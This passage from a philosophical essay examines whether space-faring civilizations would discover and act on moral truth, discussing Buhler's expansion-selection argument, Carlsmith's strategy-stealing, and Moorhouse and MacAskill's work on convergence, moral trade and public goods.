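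But some conditions may work against each other. People who will accept any moral conclusion, however counterintuitive, are more likely to accept a false one, so whatever helps with the fourth condition may hurt the fifth. The seventh is also more demanding than it looks, because it must hold forever and small risks add up. A civilization with a 0.1 percent chance per century of losing its values would have only about a 37 percent chance of keeping them for 100,000 years.

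### Two countries in space

Buhler then supposes that many agents do meet all seven conditions, and argues that their impact would still be marginal. He imagines that Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which requires maximizing something valuable minus something bad. France wants roughly to occupy as much of space as it can. Both need ships and weapons, but the Danes also have to spend resources on what Buhler calls colonization safety, which is making sure that their colonies really end up promoting Denmark's goal. The French can put everything into ships and weapons.

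Suppose each country starts with 100 star systems, and a system produces enough in a century to settle one more. France spends all its output on settlement, so its territory doubles every century. Denmark spends a tenth on safety, so its territory grows by 90 percent each century. After ten centuries Denmark has about 37 percent of all the settled systems, after fifty it has about 7 percent, and after a hundred it has less than 1 percent. In a footnote, Buhler suggests the Danes might even conclude that they shouldn't colonize space at all, because a war with France or with aliens would do too much harm.

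Denmark fails differently from an unmoved civilization such as Amorality, whose moral scientists have no motive to act on what they know. The Danes do act on what they know, and they lose ground because of it. If France knows the moral truth as well as Denmark does, then France is the unmoved civilization, and it expands exactly as fast as it would if it were ignorant.

More motivation would help an unmoved civilization, but it might not help Denmark. If the Danes cut their spending on safety to 5 percent, they would hold about 22 percent of the settled systems after fifty centuries instead of 7 percent. Even if half of these colonies turned out badly and were worth nothing, the Danes would have 11 percent in good order, still more than 7. So Danes who cared only about results would spend less on safety. Danes who thought it wrong to found any colony that might mistreat people would not,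 and their stronger scruples would lose them more territory.

The same thing can happen inside Denmark. A Danish province that skips the safety work will found more colonies than its neighbors, and its colonies may skip the work too. Buhler's May 2023 follow-up, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, distinguishes this competition within a civilization from competition between civilizations. He thinks the first matters far more, unless the civilization permanently fixes its values early. After enough generations, Danish colonists might still read their moral literature but no longer act on it.

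### Whether Denmark has to pay

Buhler's example matters most if Denmark has to devote resources to safety during the race. In the follow-up, he considers the reply that Denmark could expand first and pursue its real goals later. He cites Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives would expand nearly as fast as "Locusts", who want only to expand. Buhler finds this argument thought-provoking but far from unassailable, and he is quite uncertain how strongly selection favors expansionist values.

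In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a general version of this reply. He calls it the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to Paul Christiano. A utilitarian competing with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can copy its strategy until the resources are secured, then use them for something better. If so, good values are no handicap. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, have frail people to protect, or find that the most competitive strategy involves a lot of suffering. They may also stop to think about things that less reflective rivals ignore. And they may want to keep the resources, while a rival that cares only about expanding would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster.

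How far Denmark falls behind by acting on the moral truth depends on what that truth requires. If it requires only as many happy people as possible in the end, the Danes can settle first and do the careful work afterward, at least if their colonies still care by then. But if it forbids causing suffering along the way, they have to accept a disadvantage from the start.

A commenter on Buhler's follow-up suggested that with very efficient engines, even slightly expansionist civilizations would spread at close to the speed of light, so extremely expansionist ones would have little advantage. That would help the Danes if they lived far from France. But if both countries start from Earth with equally fast ships, and the Danes spend ten years debating whether to go while the French leave immediately, the French will reach every star first and the Danes could lose everything. A commenter on Carlsmith's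 talk similarly worried that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who want to reflect. The same commenter thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that space warfare favors defenders, and so expects unchecked competition with locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20 percent.

The Danes might also negotiate. Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave everyone worse off, which both sides have a reason to stop, from races against locusts, who enjoy the race itself. Buhler's French seem to fall in between. They want territory, so they might accept a treaty that gave them as much as they expected to win and saved both sides the cost of weapons. They also don't mind what happens on their land, so the Danes could offer them a few systems in return for a promise to treat the people in their other systems well. This would work only if each side could check that the other was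 keeping its word.

If negotiation fails, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts, although he worries that a government strong enough to enforce them could become tyrannical or stagnant. He also thinks a future controlled by locusts might still have some value, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with that intelligence. He is less hopeful that they would be kind to the weak.

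### Whether power requires philosophy

Wei Dai objected in a comment on Buhler's original post. He quoted the first of the possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, in which most species that cross the galaxy discover what they should prefer, and added a reason to take it seriously:

1. There may be a general activity, "doing philosophy", that can discover philosophical truths of every kind.
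2. A civilization may be unable to become truly powerful unless it can do philosophy and is generally motivated by the results.
3. If moral truths are among the results, truly powerful civilizations will tend to discover them and be motivated by them.

If this is right, competition favors the moral truth, at least indirectly. France would have to choose between staying weak and becoming more like Denmark. As evidence, Dai says that philosophy helped the West dominate the Earth by inventing logic and science. He also mentions recent ideas about acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between parties who cannot communicate but can predict one another. He says he is very uncertain and has little idea what doing philosophy consists of.

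Buhler replied that he hadn't seriously considered this and that it changed his mind somewhat. He accepts that the most powerful civilizations might automatically meet the last five conditions, with the others left behind. But more power doesn't make it more likely that there is a moral truth or that anyone could recognize it. He also thinks that Dai's argument requires the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false, and he wants better evidence for that. He can imagine civilizations that follow the moral truth at first and later drift away from it without becoming much weaker. Another commenter thought the thesis almost certainly false for minds that natural selection produces and true for some that engineers train, in which case Dai's argument would apply less to machines.

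The history of the West is an awkward example for Dai. One commenter on Buhler's post pointed out that the West's rise involved genocides in the Americas, colonization and two world wars, and that the treatment of farmed animals has got worse. On this view, logic and science gave the West better ships and guns whether or not anyone used them well. When Dai claimed in another post that human philosophy is surprisingly effective, a critic objected that he had counted mathematics and economics as philosophy, and that his only example of philosophy proper, ethics, did not look very useful.

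The weak point in the second step is Dai's assumption that people who ignore philosophical arguments about ethics will also get worse at following the ones that help win wars. A country that ignored the results of logic would build bad computers, and its rivals would soon overtake it. But Virginia's planters could admit that the arguments against slavery were sound and go on selling tobacco. It may be somewhat hard to ignore only the moral arguments, since someone who dismisses every inconvenient argument will miss some useful ones, but people seem to manage it quite often.

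Another commenter suggested that searching for the moral truth could itself help a civilization compete. People who want to find it have a reason to avoid going extinct first, and colonizing space probably makes extinction less likely. That gives the Danes a motive to expand while they are still looking. Once they find the truth, their motive to expand will depend on what that truth is.

### Partial compliance and settled interiors

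One critic accepted that perfect obedience to the moral truth is unlikely but thought Buhler had concluded far too much from this. The critic argued that humans fail the last four conditions, yet moral facts occasionally influence them in ways that matter. Buhler agreed and said he hadn't meant to deny this. He added that the more fragile or complex the moral truth is, the further people's conduct will probably be from it.

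How much is lost depends on how good a future is when it meets only some of the conditions. Suppose that there is a moral truth, and that each of the other six conditions has an independent 80 percent chance. Then a civilization meets all six about 26 percent of the time. If a future of full compliance scores 100 and the others average 30, because people who follow the moral truth loosely still prevent a lot of suffering, the expected score is about 48. If the others average only 1, because getting the moral truth mostly right achieves almost nothing, the expected score is about 27. Simple truths about pain are probably more like the first case, since a civilization that abolished torture but overlooked some milder pains would still have done a great deal of good.

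The same critic doubted that selection would make whole civilizations expansionist. Buhler relies on the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 1998 that, far enough from the origin of a wave of colonization, colonists would mainly value whatever kept them at its leading edge. The critic replied that this pressure acts on the frontier, while in the very long run most people will live in the interior. They may descend from fast expanders, but they won't be under the same pressure.

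If a civilization grows as a sphere through evenly scattered stars and its frontier has a fixed depth, the frontier contains a smaller share of the civilization's stars as the sphere expands. A frontier 10 light-years deep contains about 27 percent of the stars when the sphere's radius is 100 light-years, and about 3 percent when it is 1,000 light-years.

A civilization also can't spend the same surplus on both expansion and internal competition. As the critic put it, "cancer cells don't build spaceships." Buhler replied that he was claiming only that those keenest on colonizing space will colonize more of it. He said he needed to think and read more about the rest.

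The critic granted that claim but said it implies little about what happens afterward. If colonists keep their values forever, selection has little variation to act on, and the civilization ends up about as expansionist as the founders who most wanted to expand. If their values drift a lot, the frontier may fill with ruthless minds racing outward, but selection in the interior will come to favor long-term survival and efficient use of materials.

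Neither of these is the same as goodness, since a settled world could survive for a million years by running extremely efficient fish farms. The interior does offer the optimist slack, meaning resources that people can use for something other than staying ahead. Buhler cites Hanson's description of our own age as a "dream time", in which people are free to value and believe almost anything. If the interior is like that, its people could follow the moral truth without losing their homes, but they would need some reason to want to.

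### If the truth moved everyone who knew it

Suppose that Mackie was wrong and there are values like Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone who knew the Form would accept it, would be right about it, and would not drift away from it while she still knew it. That would satisfy Buhler's fourth, fifth and seventh conditions. If the other four each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold would be about 41 percent, roughly twice what it was before.

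A stronger link between knowledge and motivation still would not be enough for optimism, because it does nothing to put the right people in control. It can even make matters worse. Danes who know the Form can't relax their standards to keep up with France, unless the Form itself prescribes it. And if any French citizen who learned the truth would stop putting territory first, teaching the truth would threaten French expansion, so countries that never taught it would spread faster than countries that did.

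Two of the objections to Buhler would help here, though both need support of their own. If Dai is right and nobody can become powerful without learning the moral truth, there will be no powerful country like France, and the Danes can be careful without losing to one. Alternatively, the French may win the race and then, with time to spare in the interior of their territory, take up moral philosophy and come to see the Good. They would then change how they treated everyone in that territory, which would be most of the settled universe. This is probably the optimist's best hope in this case, but it depends on the moral truth having the power to motivate that Mackie found incredible. It also depends on the French leaving people free to study moral philosophy, which a government that wanted above all to keep expanding would have strong reason to prevent if it knew how seeing the Form of the Good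 affects people.

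## A future where most people know the moral truth and few act on it

Suppose people have finished settling space and own ten thousand galaxies between them. Nobody is hungry. The machines that advise them have worked out ethics in full and found that the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with minds the size of a grain of rice, which feel a kind of joy no human can feel. Children study the proof in school at fourteen. Almost everyone accepts it but uses their galaxies for something else.

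In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how likely future people are to find out what is best and then do it, and how much a minority could achieve if most people didn't try. The answers matter to an optimist who has given up on values like Plato's, because she may not need everyone who knows the moral truth to act on it if the few who do can trade with the rest for what they need.

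### Aiming at a narrow target

The essay assumes that a mostly great future, one with most of the value it could have had, is a narrow target. On many moral views, a future without war, disease or poverty could still lose most of its possible value through one mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. But people can hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet airplanes are common because engineers look for those few.

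Moorhouse and MacAskill call the best kind of aim WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational). It occurs when most people with power come to hold the right view of what makes the future good, and that view significantly motivates them to pursue it. They ask whether this would happen in "reasonably good conditions", where nothing, such as extinction or an early decision that later generations could not reverse, has already put a great future out of reach.

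The motivation has to be *de dicto*, meaning a desire to do whatever is best. Suppose Marta turns her galaxy into an elephant reserve because she believes that this is the best use for it, then works through the proof about the rice-sized minds and accepts it. If she keeps the elephants anyway, her motivation was only what philosophers call *de re*, a desire for a particular thing that she happened to think best. If she makes room for the minds, her motivation was at least partly *de dicto*. Only a *de dicto* desire would lead her to change her plans when she learns that something else is better, and only that desire gives her a reason to find out what is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that people might acquire this desire while they reflect, so she need not have started with it.

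### Whether wanting to do right is a fetish

Many philosophers distrust this motive. Michael Smith, the internalist who explained the abortion protester's change of heart by the content of her judgment, attacks it in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Externalists explain such changes by a standing desire to be moral, but Smith thinks good people care directly about honesty, their friends and children, and other people's happiness. In his view, someone who cares about these things only because it is right to do so has made a fetish of morality.

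Bernard Williams had made a similar criticism, using the example of a man who can rescue only one of two people and rescues his wife. Williams says that if the man also needs the thought that morality permits this, he has had one thought too many.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied to Smith in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999) that the desire to be moral need not work in this way. It can lead someone to start caring about a thing, which she can then care about for its own sake. A man might take in his late neighbor's dog only because he thinks he ought to, and love it a year later. He can also want to be moral and love his friends at the same time.

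This is a good reply, and the charge of fetishism matters less to the optimist than it did to Smith. Smith's claim is about what good people are like, and it doesn't show that people with this motive are rare or that the future would go badly in their hands. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who trace the charge to Williams, reply in a footnote that the motive may be essential, because if the target is narrow, we would hit it only by coincidence unless enough people were trying to. The charge also seems weakest in cases like Marta's, because people can love their wives without consulting a theory, but nobody grows up loving minds the size of a grain of rice. A more serious worry is that someone who wants to do whatever is right will also follow a false moral theory wherever it leads.

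### If there is a moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill think WAM-convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because there would be something for everyone to converge on. But if the moral truth doesn't depend on what people want, there is no particular reason to expect it to match what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view would strike most people as very weird, even alien.

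That is plausible about galaxies but less so about everyday life. People investigate morality by starting from judgments they already trust, such as that agony is bad, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a moral truth that contradicted all of them. But familiar judgments can lead to strange conclusions. Someone who agrees that joy is good, and that more of it is better, has already accepted part of the case for the rice-sized minds.

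If judgment externalism is true, people can accept the proof without becoming more inclined to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that something like this may happen when we come to believe that we ought to give money to charity but then don't.

If judgment internalism is true, anyone who accepts the proof will feel some pull to act on it, which is a reason not to read it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to many people's reluctance to attend a lecture on their duty to give. Brian Tomasik could say that he would read the book of moral truth out of interest because he expected it not to change his behavior. A collector who expected the book to make her give away her collection might choose not to read it.

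The more strongly the proof motivates those who accept it, the more reason people have to avoid reading it. Suppose that accepting it makes a person give 5 percent of what she owns to the rice-sized minds, and that everyone is willing to read it because the share is so small. The minds then get 5 percent of the galaxies. If accepting it instead makes a person give half, and nine in ten people therefore refuse to read it, the minds still get 5 percent. A closer link between judgment and motive doesn't necessarily produce more good conduct if people can anticipate its effect on them.

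People usually need some idea of what a truth is to avoid it, and fourteen-year-olds don't choose their own syllabus, though their parents may choose it for them. A machine that could work out ethics could also tell its owner which books would change her mind, so she could avoid them without learning what was in them. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians already pick advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong.

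### If there is no moral truth

On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it, so there is almost no gap between knowing what is best and wanting it. But people want different things. By Marta's standard, accurate convergence would mean that everyone came to share her present preferences, and by her neighbor's standard, it would mean that everyone came to share his. Each wants to avoid starving much more than they want people in general to avoid it, so society can't converge on both sets of preferences.

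A more sophisticated subjectivist says that the better outcome is the one you would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this process would lead different people to the same preferences. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best, including many that no human has had. If no fact settles these questions, two people are extremely unlikely to answer them all alike. Some commenters replied that after reflection they would also want other people's preferences to be satisfied. The essay compares their confidence to that of a six-year-old who is sure that he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

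People agree on a great deal now, but that may not last. Everyone can favor health and wealth because they are useful for almost any purpose, but that agreement ends once everyone has plenty of both. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The US government pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

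Moral progress is weak evidence too. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends standing along a beach at sunset. One of them notices that the line of light on the water points straight at her and thinks she is lucky. Similarly, people in any century can look back and find that history has been moving toward their values.

They compare reflection to a walk. Two people who have each gone ten meters from the same spot must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If the steps are random, the expected distance between the two people grows with the square root of time, so people who have reflected a hundred times as long will on average be ten times as far apart.

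The convergent morality thesis is more hopeful and doesn't require moral realism. It holds that a fair share of all possible minds, ours included, would end up wanting roughly the same things if they reflected long enough. People often change their moral views because of arguments that would have persuaded their younger selves, and they tend to move toward the opinions of those who have thought longest about a question. If reflection works like this, people who start with different moral views would end up with similar ones. Someone who had to hand the universe to a stranger might care less about the stranger's current opinions than about whether she would try hard to find out what is right.

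All of this evidence comes from humans, many of whom have read the same books and want one another's approval. A species that loves paperclips and another that loves staples might both work out rules against theft, because both need orderly factories, and still disagree completely about what the factories should make. So the thesis seems fairly plausible for rules that help people live together, but much less plausible for what they should do with a galaxy.

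Learning about the world might also change what people ultimately want. *Science informed normativity* treats realism and anti-realism as the two ends of a spectrum of how far values converge. In one of its examples, an egoist and a utilitarian both come to accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so the egoist no longer has a single "future self" to be selfish about. She might then care somewhat about everyone, like the utilitarian, or only about her own next few minutes.

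Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more likely that nearly all kinds of mind could converge on the same answer, or that hardly any could, than that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences seem too vague to pick out a narrow target, so something in the world, such as very strong arguments, would have to draw people toward it, and would presumably draw aliens too.

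Even if the thesis is true, it is about what people would want after a great deal of reflection, and they may not defer to the people they would become. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether you would spend the money for your partner's birthday present differently if you suspected that, after countless years of ethical thought, you would no longer favor your partner over a stranger. You probably wouldn't, and having the arguments explained to you might not help much, which they compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

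### What 1 percent can buy

For these reasons, Moorhouse and MacAskill think WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not there is a moral truth. They put more hope in trade between people who care about what is best and people who don't. *Moral Trade* (2015), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how people can trade for moral reasons. In one example, Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives up meat in return for Victoria giving several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty, which he cares about. Victoria cares much more about animals than about poverty, and the deal roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025), an early draft that formalizes the idea, argues that even pro-life and pro-choice advocates could make deals like this if they structured them correctly.

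The gains could be much larger in space. Suppose 1 percent of people want to fill galaxies with the rice-sized minds, and value each additional galaxy as much as the last. The other 99 percent also accept the proof, but they mainly want a pleasant life close to home, so they value a star in the Milky Way two million times as much as a star anywhere else. There are ten thousand galaxies of the same size, and everyone owns an equal share of them all, so the minority owns 1 percent of the Milky Way and 1 percent of the other galaxies.

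If nobody trades, the minds get 1 percent of the stars. But the majority value the minority's hundredth of the Milky Way as much as 20,000 distant galaxies, and they own only about 9,900, so they will gladly trade all of them for it. The majority then have the whole Milky Way, and the minds have every other galaxy, or 99.99 percent of the total. The majority could hold out for better terms, but even if they kept half of the distant galaxies, the minds would have about 50 percent.

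The majority would have agreed to this deal even if they had never seen the proof and thought the tiny minds were a harmless hobby. But the minority needed the right theory, since with a false one they could have bought the same galaxies and filled them with something worthless. Teaching everyone the proof is one way to make sure that the few who will act on it learn it.

Suppose instead that each member of the majority wants to build shrines to himself, values two galaxies of shrines exactly twice as much as one, and doesn't care where they are. The minority can then trade its hundredth of the Milky Way for only a hundredth of some other galaxy, so it gains nothing from trading and the minds still get only 1 percent.

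The minority might still find a use of a galaxy that suits both sides. Suppose the shrines could house the minds if they were half a percent smaller, and that the minds did half as well there as in a galaxy of their own. The minority could offer the majority 60 of their 100 galaxies if all the shrines housed minds. The majority would end up with slightly more shrine than before, and the minds would do about as well as if they had 5,000 galaxies to themselves. But if the minds did only a thousandth as well in a shrine, no such trade would suit both sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this second kind of case is more typical, because the best use of a galaxy on one unlimited view is probably a poor one on another. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

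The majority in a very rich civilization would probably include some people with limited wants and some with unlimited wants. Once people have satisfied their limited wants, they may turn to unlimited ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If so, the 1 percent in the example would compete with another 9 percent for the galaxies that everyone else was happy to sell, and might get about a tenth of them.

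The moral truth might also turn out to limit how much value comes from repeating the same kind of life. Forethought's *The Saturation View*, by MacAskill and Christian Tarsney, has since proposed a theory of population ethics with this feature. According to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, the theory arranges all possible kinds of experience on a map, and each additional copy of the same kind of life adds less value until the value from that part of the map reaches a ceiling. On a view like this, the minority would want many different kinds of mind instead of endless copies of one. Depending on how large the map is, they might achieve a good deal of what matters with only their own hundred galaxies.

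### How many people hold power

Trade can't help if nobody with power cares about what is best. If ten rulers own everything, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of caring, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them does. If a million people share power and 1 percent of them care, about 10,000 do. On average, the people who care own the same share in both cases, but in the first example above, 1 percent of the wealth was enough to buy almost everything. Under those conditions, a great future is nearly certain if power is spread widely, but has only about a one-in-ten chance if ten rulers hold it all.

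In a comment on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), OscarD set out the general argument. A smaller ruling group only makes the outcome more variable, but that variability is bad if giving good people 10 percent of power is less than ten times as good as giving them 1 percent. MacAskill replied that he and Moorhouse had meant this. OscarD also pointed out that people who seek power may have worse values than average.

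OscarD also thought that the minority might win by persuasion. Most people follow the ethics that polite society requires, so a few who seek the truth could gradually change what it requires. Moorhouse answered that this works if true moral views are the most persuasive, and worried that bad views might spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD agreed but thought that truth was unlikely to make a view less persuasive, except perhaps where the truth was very convoluted. The proof about the rice-sized minds might be such a case. Most people in this future already believe the moral truth, so persuasion would also have to change what they want.

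### When everyone cares a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) proposes a solution to the shrine example. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each of them values a galaxy of shrines to himself a thousand times as much as a galaxy of rice-sized minds, and doesn't care about anyone else's shrines. Acting separately, they all build shrines. But if they all agree to use their galaxies for minds instead, each gives up one galaxy of shrines and gets a million galaxies of minds, which he values a thousand times as much.

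Weak moral motives become much more valuable if people can agree to pool their resources. A motive too weak to change what one person does alone can change what a million people do if they all share it and act together. Widespread moral knowledge also matters, because it gives these people the same goal. If each of them had a slight wish to do what was best but a different idea of what that was, they would have no common reason to pool their galaxies.

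A civilization that was not moved at all by the moral truth would gain nothing, because zero concern multiplied by a million people is zero. The number of people also has to exceed the ratio of how much each wants private goods to how much each wants the shared good. A dictator, as one person, would therefore build shrines, much as the superintelligence that gave morality 20 percent of the weight used every star for computing. Forethought illustrates this with $100 trillion and people who care a great deal about basic needs, quite a lot about private projects, and very little about a good that everyone values.

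| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Getting people to coordinate is hard because each would most like everyone else to pay for the minds while he keeps his shrines. Clever contracts might not prevent this, since a person could alter his own mind to stop caring about the shared good and so have no reason to pay for it. Forethought therefore favors a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. But if people spend a fixed share of their wealth on morality whatever it buys, as their behavior today might suggest, coordination will not make them spend more. They could also agree on something bad, such as satisfying a shared taste for cruelty.

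*Moral public goods* also discusses another possible route, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains huge numbers of agents who reason alike, one agent's choice to fund the shared good is evidence that the others are choosing it too. Nobody can then expect to keep his shrines while the others pay, and even a dictator has a reason to contribute. But this works only for people who accept an unusual theory of rational choice, on which you can have reason to do something because it would be evidence about what distant strangers do.

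### Threats

People who can trade can also make threats. A shrine builder who wants the minority's galaxies could promise to fill one of his own with minds in agony unless the minority hands theirs over. Whether they give in or refuse, they will probably think the world would have been better without him.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which people use 1 percent of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If good and bad count equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources could have produced and one for the harm they cause instead. But if bad counts a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good from the other 99 percent, and the future is worse than nothing. People with the right moral view may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their wealth to extortion even if nobody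 ever carried out a threat.

They say they haven't looked deeply into threats, despite the subject's importance. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to make them. They also doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats. People have outlawed some kinds, such as blackmail, but drawing the line for every value anyone might hold would be much harder.

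Common knowledge of the moral truth might make this problem slightly worse. If everyone has studied the proof, the shrine builder knows exactly what the minority can't bear to see. In a civilization that didn't know the moral truth, he would have to find this out, though he could probably do so by asking them.

### Great futures that nobody aimed at

A whole civilization might do well without its people wanting to do what is right, just as Huckleberry Finn did a great deal for Jim without wanting to do what was right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a ship's crew who don't care about reaching an island but do their jobs because they won't be paid otherwise, and the ship still arrives. Similarly, people have mostly wanted wealth for themselves and their families, and the whole world has become much richer as a result.

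They don't think this would be enough for a mostly great future. Self-interest gives people little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and it can give them a reason to create bad ones, such as those of digital servants. The best experiences may also be ones that only a different kind of mind can have, perhaps that of a creature the size of a grain of rice, and people who want joy for themselves will not fill their galaxies with such creatures.

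Moorhouse and MacAskill take one exception seriously. Perhaps goodness is a property we directly feel in our experiences, so that anyone who has a very good experience tends to believe it is good. If that were true, and the best future were the one with the most well-being, people who looked for the best experiences for themselves might all find the same ones, though they would have to be capable of having those experiences. They see some merit in these views but don't think anyone should be confident in them.

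Other motives could also produce good things as a side effect. Nearly any large project requires people to acquire knowledge, which may be valuable in itself. But a civilization that wants knowledge only for its projects will stop acquiring it once it has enough for them, just as someone who wants to be well read will end up with fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

This argument is convincing if the target is as narrow as Moorhouse and MacAskill think. Sympathy like Huck's is a poor guide to what the best possible experiences are, but a fairly good guide to whether somebody is suffering. So ordinary motives could make the future much better than the present, and they would work best if the moral truth were mainly about pain.

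### What 5 to 10 percent measures

MacAskill's best guess is that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is about 5 to 10 percent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought it was below 1 percent. Some of the arguments in the essay raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and a deeper analysis lowered it a little.

The number is an expected value, measured as a fraction of the best feasible future, not the probability of a good one. A 7 percent chance of the best future and a 93 percent chance of a worthless one would have the same expected value as the certainty of a future 7 percent as good as the best. In their summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the estimate a "big caveat" because it leaves out s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Threats could make some futures worse than nothing, so including these risks would lower the figure, perhaps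 by a lot.

A future that scores 5 percent can still be good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, which the Effective Altruism Forum hosted in April 2026, Moorhouse warned that this measure can make low-scoring futures sound barren. Our own world, even without its pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joy and freedom would be no less real. He also listed some more optimistic positions that he thinks are weaker than they look but "not totally doomed". One is to trust that whatever processes guide the future will converge on what is valuable. Another is to need only one's own neighborhood to go well and expect the rest of the universe to avoid anything repugnant, perhaps through trade.

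A reader in the same thread questioned whether anyone should aim for the island. The reader instead pictured society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and thought people should improve the ship. The voyage to the island will probably fail on Moorhouse and MacAskill's own analysis, so it might be wiser to look for waters that are very good, easy to reach and hard to drift out of.

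How much the two approaches differ depends on the moral truth. If the best future is one filled with joyful, rice-sized minds, aiming only for a pleasant future will miss nearly all the value. If morality is mostly about avoiding agony, a pleasant future may be close to the best one. The reader's approach also demands less of people's motives, because many more of them will work to end a torment they can recognize than to fill a galaxy with a joy they can't. Ten thousand galaxies of shrines, tended by happy and well-paid gardeners, might score close to zero on MacAskill's scale, even though the gardeners could have better lives than almost anyone has had so far.
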